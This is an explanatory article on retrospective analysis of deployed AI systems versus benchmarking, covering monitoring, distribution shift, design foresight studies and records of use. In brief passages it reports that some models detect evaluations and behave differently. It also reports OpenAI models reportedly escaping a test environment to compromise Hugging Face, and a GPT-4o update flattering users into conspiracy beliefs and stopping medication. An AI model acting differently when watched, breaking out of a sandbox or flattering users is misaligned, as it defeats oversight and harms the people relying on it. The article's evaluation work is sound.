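# Retrospective analysis of deployed AI systems

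## What is retrospective analysis, and how does it differ from benchmarking?

Retrospective analysis of a deployed AI system is a review of how the system performed in real use and why. Reviewers work from records of that use, such as conversations, actions and outcomes. They compare the situations the designers expected with the ones users brought, and they propose changes to the system or to the way people work with it. The system may be a chatbot, a program that writes code, a hospital warning system or a driverless car.

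Much of the published evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, used to compare systems. Developers and outside testers run them before a system's release, and buyers and regulators read the scores. A high score is good evidence of how a system performs on those tasks, but records of use are needed to find out how far that result holds once people are using the system.

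### Terms

Suppose a phone company builds an assistant to answer customers' questions about their bills. Before release, its engineers run a benchmark, in which the assistant answers 1,000 stored questions and a program marks each answer against a key. They also pay a few outsiders to try to trick the assistant into revealing other customers' data, which is called red-teaming. Both are forms of pre-deployment evaluation, which means any test of a system before its release to users. Guidance on benchmarks often doesn't cover other kinds of pre-deployment evaluation. For example, the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international measurement network, excludes red-teaming and tests of agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools.

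Deployment means putting the system into operation for real users. From then on, the company stores records of real use, called production data, and monitors the system by counting how many conversations end with a transfer to a human. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she owes nothing, and the company cuts off her line when she does not pay, that is an incident, an event in which a deployed system caused harm or nearly did. The engineers then write a postmortem, a document that describes this one failure, its causes and the changes that follow. A retrospective analysis can include postmortems but is usually wider. It might cover half a year of conversations, both good and bad, to find out why the assistant coped with some customers and failed others.

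Others use these terms more loosely. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation can take place before or after deployment, and incident reporting also covers misuse and failures during development. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking for comments on what "testing" and "evaluation" should mean, in its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Public databases of AI incidents each apply their own criteria, so the incident counts in two documents may cover different things.

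### What monitoring covers

Monitoring, at least, has a careful working definition. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, defines the post-deployment period as starting once a system is in at least partial working operation. Monitoring is any type of measurement in that period, continuous or otherwise, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The term covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes a survey of how many firms have adopted AI.

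Rao and colleagues give monitoring three purposes: checking that a system works reliably and as expected in real conditions, tracking unforeseen outputs and drift (a change over time in the inputs or the system's performance), and identifying unexpected consequences of placing a system in a new or changing context. They argue that monitoring is needed because pre-deployment tests mostly run in controlled settings, while an AI system may respond differently to the same input when it is repeated, and users vary their behaviour in ways that testers cannot reproduce in advance. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may act differently at other times.

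The idea is older than generative AI. Software engineers had begun to settle on common practices for automated testing and monitoring by 2008, and later adapted them to machine learning. Drawing on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, NIST staff divided the newer field into six areas: whether the system still functions as intended, whether its infrastructure gives steady service, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on human well-being. Workshop participants also described many barriers, from cost to privacy.

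Monitoring supplies much of the material for retrospective analysis, but it can measure a change without explaining it. If the phone company's monitor shows that transfers to humans rose from 8% to 15% in May, a manager knows that something changed. The cause may be a new version of the model, a confusing new price plan or many new customers. Retrospective analysis investigates which it was and whether the designers could have prepared for it.

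### The two methods compared

The table sets benchmarking beside retrospective analysis.

| | Benchmarking | Retrospective analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs? | The authors of the test, in advance | Users, in the course of their own affairs; reviewers then decide which records to read |
| What counts as a correct result? | Whatever satisfies a scoring rule that the authors wrote beforehand | Often an open question, which reviewers settle from later outcomes or by a written standard |
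| When does the answer arrive? | Within minutes or days, usually before release | After weeks or months of use, or after an incident |
| What does it cost if the system fails? | Usually a lower score | Possibly money, time or health, and the loss falls on a real person before any reviewer sees it |
| Which decision does it serve? | Whether to release a system, and which of several to choose | What to repair, restrict or withdraw, and what to test next time |

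The fixed rule in the row on correct results is both a strength of benchmarks and a source of error. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from a test of customer-service agents. In a task about a flight booking, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had thought of, but it failed under the scoring rule. A reviewer of real bookings would probably have noticed that the customer was satisfied, and perhaps also that the airline had a loophole to close.

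Real use has the opposite difficulty. Anthropic notes in its comparison of methods that production monitoring shows how people really behave but provides no agreed right answer for grading. For example, a customer who leaves after one reply may have got what she wanted or given up.

Some methods lie between the two columns. NIST (2025) defines a field test as one in which human testers use an application in realistic settings. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang et al., 2025) describes shadowing studies, in which professionals or evaluators can see a system's output but nobody acts on it. A hospital could run a diagnostic model this way on its own patients for a month without putting any of them at risk. Such studies use realistic inputs and finish before the system can do damage, but they miss whatever changes once people start to rely on the output.

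### What benchmarks do better

The advantage of benchmarks is clearest when comparing systems. Two assistants in service at two companies meet different customers, and the one with the harder customers may look worse even if it is better. A benchmark gives both the same tasks under the same rule. Jabbour and colleagues credit this consistency for the dominance of benchmarks in the field, since it lets researchers track progress on a problem and identify the best current methods. Engineers can also repeat a benchmark after every change to the code, over thousands of tasks, without affecting users. Benchmarking is also inexpensive, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends it particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, while conceding that it cannot meet every objective of evaluation.

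A benchmark can produce the same wrong score every time it is run. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another benchmark for agents. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grading program had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After these faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive software framework, its score rose to 95%. Benchmark errors can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it, so low scores need as much checking as high ones.

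Benchmarks and other advance tests also have an advantage with rare and severe events. Suppose a dangerous fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. A reviewer who reads 10,000 conversations at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no example of it, whereas a tester can write 500 questions targeting the fault and run them in an afternoon. For some harms, testing first is the only acceptable option, because waiting for production data would mean waiting for the harm to occur. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

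Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. Tests can also cause harm. The PYMNTS trade press article *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, an outside platform.

### How 94.4% becomes 81%

A sound benchmark can still mislead about how a system performs in use. In an example with invented numbers, 80% of the questions in the test set for the phone company's assistant are routine, and the assistant handles 98% of those correctly. The other 20% are complex, such as disputes that involve several accounts, and it handles 80% of those correctly. After release, half the questions are routine and 30% are complex. The remaining 20% are of a kind that the test set lacked, in which customers photograph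 a letter from the company and ask what it means. The assistant gets 40% of these right.

| Kind of question | Success rate | Share of test set | Share in use | Failures per 100 questions in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98% | 80% | 50% | 1 |
| Complex | 80% | 20% | 30% | 6 |
| Photographed letter | 40% | 0% | 20% | 12 |

Overall success is the sum, over the kinds of question, of each kind's share multiplied by its success rate:

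- in the test, 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.944, or 94.4%;
- in use, 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.81, or 81%.

The assistant itself has not changed, and its success rates on routine and on complex questions have stayed the same. Yet its failures have risen from 5.6 to 19 per 100 questions. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the mix of situations in a system's tests and the mix that arises in use.

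The fall of 13.4 percentage points has two parts, which call for different remedies. If customers had sent only routine and complex questions, in the new proportion of five to three, success would have been 91.25%, so about 3 points of the fall come from the larger share of complex questions. The company could have calculated that loss before release by reweighting the old results, had it known the proportions. The other 10 points or so come from the photographed letters. Reweighting could not have revealed this loss, because the original test included no photographed letters. Better statistics on that test would not have helped either. NIST has developed a method that in many cases measures the uncertainty of benchmark results more precisely than current techniques, and tried it on 22 language models. A buyer could use such an error margin to judge how far to trust the 94.4% as a measure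 of performance on typed questions, but not to judge performance on photographs.

The overall rate of 81% is not enough to identify the cause. If the mix of questions had stayed as it was in the test, but a faulty update had cut success on routine questions from 98% to 81.25%, the overall rate would also have been 81%. In that case the engineers should undo the update, whereas if the mix changed, they should teach the assistant to read letters. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer has to sort the production data by kind of question and compare success within each kind, which is a large part of what distinguishes a retrospective analysis from a dashboard.

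Benchmark scores and real outcomes can differ even without distribution shift. For example, users may bring the expected problem but describe it badly. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) points out that medical tests of language models rest on the unstated assumption that a real user gives all the relevant information in one clean message and then follows the advice perfectly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models that researchers had trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models made errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the more reliable versions, but their benchmark scores stayed close because the tests did not measure the behaviour that got worse.

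*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues from gaps like these that anyone who makes a claim about a system's behaviour should state the level the evidence comes from: the model, a single response, an interaction with a user, or a deployment in its full context. The paper's audit of ten influential benchmarks found the evidence concentrated on single responses. Benchmarks are still useful under this rule, but anyone who uses scores on single responses to make a promise about a product has to show that the scores support it.

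### Would better benchmarks be enough?

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) is the most direct attempt to collect cases in which benchmark scores and outcomes diverged. The cases come from education, software engineering, healthcare and law. The paper gives their number as 28 in most places, 25 in one section and 24 in a caption. Mondal and Bhardwaj derive three kinds of failure from them.

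"Proxy displacement" occurs when evaluators mistake something easy to measure for the thing that matters. An algorithm for selecting patients for extra care predicted the cost of treatment, and its users treated cost as a measure of medical need. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients were typically sicker, with 26.3% more chronic illnesses on average than White patients. Without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those the program enrolled automatically, instead of 17.7%.

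"Temporal collapse" is the mistake of reading a short-term result as a lasting one. Mental-health chatbots have reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but the evidence of benefit at longer follow-up is weak and mixed. "Distributional concealment" occurs when a good average hides bad results for some group or setting. Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate this with an imaginary coding assistant that solves 89% of benchmark problems and speeds up work by 32%. In their example, senior engineers benefit, but junior engineers lose skill and security reviewers fare even worse.

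They instead propose measuring utility, which they define as a person's capability after using the system minus their capability before. They report it separately for each group of users, each goal and each setting, because a single total would hide the differences again. The same approach can be used retrospectively. For the Epic sepsis model, a hospital alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection, they would have reviewers ask whether the alerts added anything to what clinicians already knew, whether performance held up over time, where the failures clustered, whether staff acted on the alerts, and whether outsiders could recompute the answers.

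Harder and cleaner benchmarks would solve only part of the problem. Mondal and Bhardwaj welcome tests that change over time and tests whose answers cannot leak into training data, and they want to keep benchmarks for rapid development and low-stakes tracking. But a harder test can still measure cost instead of medical need, or fluency instead of correctness, and a test given only once cannot show whether a student still knows the material a month later.

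This argument is convincing against harder versions of the same test, but less convincing against a test with a better measure. A developer could have discovered the bias in the care algorithm before any hospital used it by comparing patients' risk scores with their chronic illnesses rather than their bills. Researchers running a trial before release can also call students back after a month. The case for retrospective analysis rests mainly on the fact that no advance test can fully reproduce the real mix of cases or the habits people form around a system once they depend on it.

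Mondal and Bhardwaj do not regard monitoring as a substitute for better evaluation, because it detects harm only after a rollout. They add that monitoring in a hospital may show that a clinical system is failing without showing whether the cause is the model, how clinicians use it, or the local routine.

Their collection is weaker as evidence of how common the problem is. Some entries don't involve deployed generative systems. One concerns false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care, and another is inferred from memory experiments that predate ChatGPT by more than a decade. The well-known finding that about 40% of the programs written by GitHub's Copilot contained a security weakness itself comes from a test, in which researchers gave the tool tasks they had devised.

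Even if all 28 cases were flawless, they would not show how often systems with good scores disappoint in use, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose them for the gap between score and outcome. The same list could result if 30 systems had good scores and 28 of them disappointed, or if 30,000 had good scores and nearly all of them worked. To find the frequency, a researcher would have to take every system that passed a given benchmark in a given year, follow all of them into use, and count how many disappointed.

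## Why is it hard for designers to anticipate how a system will be used?

The phone company's engineers did not test the assistant on photographed letters because it had not occurred to them that customers would send any. They decided how the assistant would respond months before anyone used it, for people they would never meet. They had to imagine many possible situations, whereas a customer holding a letter can see the only one she has to deal with.

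### A division of labour across time

For decades, engineering psychologists asked which tasks should go to a machine and which to a person. The best-known answer is a list in a 1951 report edited by Paul Fitts, according to which people are better at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines are better at repeating routine work and responding quickly. Such lists go out of date as machines improve. In *How Developers Anticipate User Behavior in the Design of Assistance Systems*, Krinner (2007) instead proposed comparing developers, who plan a system in advance, with operators or users, who act once the situation has arrived. On this view, an automatic function is a decision that a developer made earlier on someone else's behalf. Her German dissertation, *Design von Assistenz* (2008), takes up Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 point that using automation to make a system less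 vulnerable to operators' errors makes it more vulnerable to designers' errors.

Developers have time to think, and the responses they program can be faster and more exact than a person's, but users know the facts of the case. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Ateo*, which describes the research project Krinner belonged to, says that developers can write suitable algorithms for predictable problems. It adds that analyses of accidents show developers cannot consider every combination of disturbances, while operators cannot always act as quickly and accurately as an emergency requires.

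The number of situations a system can face grows quickly as disturbances combine. If 20 disturbances are possible, each either present or absent, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. A team cannot think through a million cases, and the list of 20 includes only the disturbances the team foresaw.

### Krinner's experiment

Many designers believe that contact with users leads to more usable systems. Krinner tested whether such contact changes what developers provide for. She recruited 62 advanced students of technical subjects such as electrical engineering and computer science, and had them work in pairs. Each of the 31 pairs had to design assistance for a simple task in which two users with joysticks jointly steer one object along a road on a screen. The users should be fast and accurate, and they have to agree on a branch when the road forks.

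All the teams read a detailed description of the task, and ten teams received nothing more. Another ten also did the steering themselves for about eight minutes. The remaining eleven watched a recording of typical problems and could ask the users questions, which the experimenter answered on the users' behalf. The teams then sketched their ideas on paper or a whiteboard in sessions of one to two hours.

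They produced 39 designs. Krinner used an existing scheme to classify them by the stages of human action each supported. The examples in the table only illustrate each kind of support.

| Stage of action | Example of support | Designs, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A display of the current speed | 37 |
| Motivation and goals: warning | An alert before a sharp bend | 30 |
| Decision making | A recommendation at a fork | 26 |
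| Carrying out the action | Automatic braking | 15 |
| Checking the result | A report on accuracy after each stretch | 12 |
| Motivation and goals: coaching | Encouragement or practice | 6 |
| Integration of information | Help in combining several readings into one picture | 0 |

Nearly all the designs showed users more information, but none helped them interpret it. Two people can see their speed, their position and both joysticks, and still not realise that they leave the road at bends because one is steering for speed and the other for accuracy.

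More contact made almost no measurable difference. The teams averaged 1.3 designs each, and neither the number of designs (p = 0.58) nor the number of stages they supported (p = 0.55) differed significantly between the conditions. The clearest exception was at the forks, where teams that had done the steering mostly included nothing to help the two users decide, while teams that had watched the recording preferred automatic advice. Krinner suggests that the teams that steered may have had no trouble at forks themselves. If so, their eight minutes of first-hand experience led them to underestimate the trouble other people would have.

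This is weak evidence against involving users. With groups this small, even a large difference could go undetected. If 8 of 10 teams in one condition had supported some stage and only 4 of 10 in another, the difference would not have been statistically significant (p ≈ 0.17 on an exact test). The participants were students, and the written description may have been so thorough that further contact added little. The eleven teams with questions never spoke to a user. In the dissertation, Krinner adds that she did not assign teams to conditions at random, although the groups did not differ in age, subject or experience. The zero for integration of information is more striking because it held in every condition, but it too depends on the scheme, which she concedes may not fit the material perfectly.

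The dissertation also reports an effect on how the teams worked. Half of the ten teams with only the description fixed on one solution early, compared with three of the ten that had tried the steering and none of the eleven that could ask questions. The teams that could ask questions explored more widely but still arrived at similar designs. One possible reason is that all the teams started from the same familiar products. Thirty of the 31 discussed driver-assistance systems in cars, and 25 discussed racing games. Teams may have felt finished once they had matched a lane-keeping aid they already knew.

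In a follow-up, seven teams of three each had a technical student, a psychology student and a design student. They had the description and the recording, took a turn at steering and could ask questions. They discussed more topics than the ten teams that had only read the description (8.9 of a possible 12, against 6.3), and their designs supported about one more stage of action on average. Five of the seven helped users check the results of their actions, against two of the ten. Krinner thinks the mix of disciplines was the most likely cause, but these teams were also larger and better informed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the mix.

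Members of these larger teams rated trying the task themselves as more important than questioning users, even though trying it had shown no measurable benefit in the first experiment. When asked what else would have helped, they most often named a chance to build the design and try it out (38%), followed by information about where people would use it (29%).

To find out which designs were good, Krinner then selected 30 and asked 23 specialists in assistance systems to rate five each from descriptions. Twenty of them, from universities and companies such as Volkswagen and Bosch, returned ratings, so three or four people judged each design. Their agreement across all questions was 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean practically none. One design used matching colours to guide users to the ideal speed. One expert wrote that this made the speed easy to reach, but another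 called it ergonomic nonsense that would take up too much attention.

She gave up her plan to use the ratings to choose which designs to build. Nobody had built or tested any of the designs when she finished, so the experiments show what developers thought of but not how well it would have worked. The wider project aimed to compare developers' provisions with operators' live interventions. Four years later Schulze (2012), in *Die Integration von Automatiken in das ATEO Master Display*, was still integrating automatic functions into the operator's display.

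### A photocopier with a plan

Krinner's teams worked on paper and had to imagine their users. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had earlier filmed real people using a working help system that guided them through the use of a photocopier. She described the study in *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a thesis published by Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and turned into a book in 1987.

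Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, explains the thinking behind such "expert help systems". When users could not understand a machine, engineers would build one that could understand them. They would reduce a user's problem to a goal, and the program would plan how to reach it and guide the user through the steps. According to Anderson's essay on ethnography and system design, the copier's designers expected their interface to avoid the familiar problems of comprehension, but it failed.

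The designers assumed that a user's purpose provides enough context to interpret what she does. According to a summary of *Plans and Situated Actions*, the program used any action it could detect to infer the user's plan, then interpreted her later actions in light of that plan. But a copier of this kind can detect only events such as a button being pressed or a cover being opened. It can't detect a puzzled look, a question to a colleague, or the reason someone pressed the button. Suchman's videotapes of first-time users captured much of what the machine missed.

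Researchers call one typical breakdown a "garden path". An invented case shows how it unfolds:

1. A user wants two-sided copies. She overlooks the setting for them and presses the start button.
2. The copier registers the button. Pressing it is also the correct next step for one-sided copies, so the program carries on with that plan and displays the next instruction.
3. The user takes the new instruction as a sign that all is well, and follows it.
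4. One-sided copies come out. By now the display shows a later step, and nothing on it points back to the setting she overlooked.
5. She blames the last thing she did, repeats it, and gets the same result.

A log of button presses would record two ordinary jobs, because the user's mistake was an acceptable action when she made it and was wrong only in light of what she intended to do.

Duguid reports that the many interactions Suchman studied rarely went according to either the user's plan or the machine's. She attributed this to designers misunderstanding what plans are. Cognitive scientists of the time treated a plan as something that comes before an action and prescribes it in whatever detail is necessary. Suchman instead thought plans derive from "situated action", which people work out in particular circumstances. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*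 quotes an interview in which she says that plans are useful in many ways, but that people have to fit them to the circumstances they meet.

If she is right, a longer list of plans would only partly have fixed the copier, because the program would still have had to work out which plan a person was following and whether that person had just abandoned it. The study is a limited guide to present systems because its subjects were beginners and the copier could detect far less than a chatbot, to which a user can describe her problem. A chatbot has a similar weakness, though, when a user leaves out the one fact that matters because she does not know it matters.

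### The tasks that designers leave to people

Designers also have to anticipate how automation will change the user's work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As Krinner summarises, designers often regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system, although designers' own errors also cause operating problems. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator every task they do not know how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and few people have thought about how to support the operator in doing them.

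Automation tends to leave operators with the hardest duties. Lee and Seppelt write in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that once a machine does the easy work, the operator gets less practice and knows less about the state of the process when something difficult happens. For example, a flight management system makes straight and level flight easier, but before landing, pilots have to program it while also communicating and following the landing procedures. Training may also lag behind the technology. On the exam the US Coast Guard used to certify radar operators, 75% of the questions tested skills that new equipment had made unnecessary, while the interpretation skills it required received too little attention.

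Bainbridge's argument implies that designers are badly placed to predict what help people will need with the tasks left to them, because designers usually leave a task to people when they could not specify it well enough to program it. They would also have to predict how people will perform after a year in which the machine has done most of the work. This is not an argument against automation itself. Lee and Seppelt report that some cargo ships and tankers now sail with 8 to 12 crew members, compared with 30 to 40 four decades earlier. But the remaining crew do a different job from their predecessors, and designers have to account for that.

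### Four kinds of outcome

A reviewer can sort the situations that arose in use by whether the designers anticipated them and whether the system and its users together handled them well. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Handled well | Handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | Confirmed design choice: a driver brakes hard, and antilock brakes vary the pressure so that the car does not skid and she can still steer | Faulty response: a ship loses its satellite signal, the navigation system switches to estimating its position, and the crew do not notice |
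| Not anticipated | Unplanned robustness or a user's workaround: pilots who rely on the autopilot risk losing their flying skills, so some switch it off to practise | Gap in foresight: a user of a copier makes a mistake that looks like a correct step, and the help system leads her further astray |

The first cell of the table shows which assumptions held, so that nobody removes a working feature in the next version. It covers a particular situation, not the whole product. Antilock brakes can do exactly what their engineers intended in a skid, but Lee and Seppelt report that they have not produced the expected safety gains, partly because drivers changed their behaviour. An engineer who had not foreseen that change would record it separately as a gap in foresight.

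The designers of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* evidently expected that its positioning signal might fail, because they built in a fallback that estimated position from speed and heading. When the signal did fail, the electronic chart showed the ship on its intended course for more than 24 hours while the error in the estimate grew. The crew trusted the chart over the boats nearby, the lights on the shore and the changing colour of the water, until the ship ran aground. Listing more possible failures would not have helped, since the designers had already anticipated this one. The design needed a fallback that the crew could not overlook, and a trial with a real crew on the bridge might have exposed the fault.

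Good results in unanticipated situations need an explanation before anyone relies on them. The system may have handled the situation by itself, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it found an unexpected solution to the flight-booking task, or users may have taken on a burden to make up for a weakness in it. A designer who doesn't know about a workaround can easily destroy it. When mariners plotted positions on paper charts, they also checked one another's work, shared their doubts and trained their juniors, though none of this was part of the formal task. Lee and Seppelt argue that losing such habits makes errors like the one on the *Royal Majesty* harder to catch.

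When a team fails to foresee a situation, the next test should include it, and a reviewer should also ask why the team missed it. The team may have known only similar products, as Krinner's students did, or the system may have had no way to detect the trouble, as with the copier.

Deciding between the two rows requires evidence of what the designers expected, preferably from a document written before the release. Without it, hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once it is known, will push cases into the upper row. Even the pilots' example is uncertain, because a designer may well have foreseen the loss of skill and accepted it.

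### Three errors of foresight

A system can produce poor results because its designers missed a situation, misjudged how often it would occur, or chose the wrong response to it. The phone company's engineers made the first error when they did not think of photographed letters, and the second when they expected 20% of questions to be complex and the real share was 30%. They could also make the third. Suppose they foresaw that some customers would be angry, estimated their number correctly, and had the assistant transfer them to a human at once. If the queue for a human is 40 minutes long, most of these customers will hang up angrier than before.

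When designers misjudge how often a situation will arise, the error is the easiest kind to correct after release, because they already have a category for the situation and only have to count. But frequencies change, so a count from the first month may be wrong by the twelfth. OpenAI, for example, was late to recognise how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier.

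Situations the team missed are harder to find, because the team counts conversations by category and has no category for what it did not imagine. If the company's software sorts every conversation into "routine" or "complex", the ones with photographed letters will lower the success rate of whichever category they land in, and the team won't be able to tell why from the numbers. Someone has to read the failed conversations to notice that many of them begin with a picture.

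Even careful reading of a design before release can miss errors of response. Krinner's experts had full descriptions of the designs and still disagreed about which would help. Members of her larger teams had wanted to build their designs and try them out themselves, and a trial with users might have settled such disputes. Such a trial can take place before release, but it will reveal the 40-minute queue only if the testers connect the assistant to the real call centre on a busy day.

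## Which records and which cases should a review use?

A reviewer has to find out which situations arose before she can sort them by whether the designers expected them. The phone company's logs may contain every conversation, but they don't show what happened after the customer closed the window. Complaints do, but only for customers who complained. The table lists the main sources.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Who usually holds it |
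|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | Inputs, outputs and actions, as far as engineers chose to store them | What users meant and what they did next | The company that runs the system |
| Random sample of use | Ordinary cases, successes included, in their true proportions | Most rare failures, and anything outside the sampling period | The same company, or researchers it admits |
| User feedback | Problems that users noticed, often with an explanation | Silent users, and errors that users overlooked | The developer, or the organisation that bought the system |
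| Complaints | Losses that someone thought worth pursuing | Small harms, and people who gave up | Companies, regulators, social media platforms |
| Public incident databases | Failures and misuse that attracted press coverage | Unreported events, most successes, the amount of use | Non-profits and international bodies, which publish them |
| Later outcomes | What became of the patient, borrower or customer | Why it happened | Hospitals, banks, public agencies |

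### Feedback, complaints and outcomes

Feedback is easy to collect but hard to calculate a rate from. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' comments on software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical notes. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors in a large US hospital system used one such product in 50,123 appointments. They sent written comments on 467 of these, or 0.93%. Only 55 doctors commented, and one of them sent 151 of the comments, almost a third.

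Of the safety comments, 18.5% were about wrong medication names, doses or instructions. Another 17.2% were about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often, so that figure is not evidence that the software does worse in sleep clinics. A reviewer also cannot count the other 99% of appointments as successes because, as Dai and colleagues point out, a physician who spots a mistake may correct it without reporting it. If all 72 medication comments were right, at least 0.14% of appointments had a problem with medication details, but the true share could be many times higher.

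Organisations often handle complaints one at a time, which hides patterns. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) say they know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole, although academics who analysed them together found worrying trends.

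Public complaints can reveal faults faster. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But that fault affected users of every kind, and the examples were entertaining to share. Complaints about a fault that harms a few people in unremarkable ways are unlikely to spread on social media.

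Later outcomes are the best evidence of whether a system's answers were right, but they take time to emerge, and another organisation often holds the records. The phone company can check outcomes more easily than most, because it can compare what the assistant told a customer with her next bill if it stored an account number with the conversation.

### Summarising conversations that nobody reads

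A large AI company cannot have staff read millions of conversations a day, and many users would object if it tried. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the program that Anthropic built to summarise conversations with its assistant, Claude. The company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
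2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm sorts them into groups called clusters.
3. The program discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
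5. Another check by a model removes any summary in which private information remains.
6. The program arranges the clusters into broad and narrow categories, which analysts can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. The tool assigned them to the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic's staff used the tool to find a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines, a pattern they could not have seen in any single conversation. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy and concluded in *CLIOPATRA* that layers of filters like these cannot guarantee privacy. Anthropic considers the kind of attack they describe impractical.

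Outside researchers can now use the tool too. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing any of them. The Stanford team found that in more than half of its conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

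Nobody can open a conversation to check its label, so a badly worded question can produce misleading categories without anyone noticing. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. METR had a better check for one of its questions. It compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and the two correlated.

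Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes other weaknesses. Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one in each. The instructions for writing summaries also favour naming harms, so ordinary legal guidance may appear under "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The published accuracy figures cover only topics, not judgements about how Claude behaved or how users felt.

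For these reasons Anthropic advises researchers to measure prevalence, the share of cases in which a behaviour occurs, with fixed categories rather than clusters, and then to read the clusters to learn what each category contains. A question about problems should allow the answer "nothing notable". The phone company could first have a model mark each conversation as resolved, unresolved or unclear, and then cluster the unresolved ones. The photographed letters would probably form their own cluster, even though no engineer had thought of a category for them.

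### Failures per conversation, per customer, per mile

A count of failures, such as how often the phone company's assistant misstates a debt, means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated debts | 400 | 1,200 |
| Conversations | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Misstated debts per 1,000 conversations | 2.0 | 1.2 |
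| Customers who used the assistant | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Misstated debts per 1,000 customers | 4 | 12 |

Suppose incidents involving an AI assistant have tripled, while the rate per conversation has fallen by 40%. An engineer who wants to know whether the assistant has improved should use the rate per conversation. But each customer now has ten conversations a month instead of two, so incidents per customer have also tripled, and a manager who has to compensate customers will care more about that rate. Both rates are correct, so a review should state which one it uses and why.

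*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) examines what goes wrong when people compare systems using records collected for another purpose. Its case is driverless cars. California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated driving stopped or a human took over. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes. Both sets of reports help regulators spot trouble, but neither can be used to rank the companies by safety.

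Lin and colleagues give five reasons why the comparison fails:

- **The event may not measure the ability.** A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than a reckless one.
- **The exposure may be missing.** The federal crash reports do not include the miles driven.
- **The conditions may differ.** One company may test on wide, dry roads and another in a crowded city.
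- **The recording may differ.** Some companies learn of more of their crashes than others do, and several reports may describe the same crash.
- **The best-informed party may have an interest in the result.** Waymo could compare crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver against human benchmarks because it had its own mileage data, which outsiders lacked.

One proposal is an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the claim, the exposure, the conditions it covers, how the data arose and who had access to them. An evaluator should start with the claim and decide what evidence it needs, rather than start with whatever data are available.

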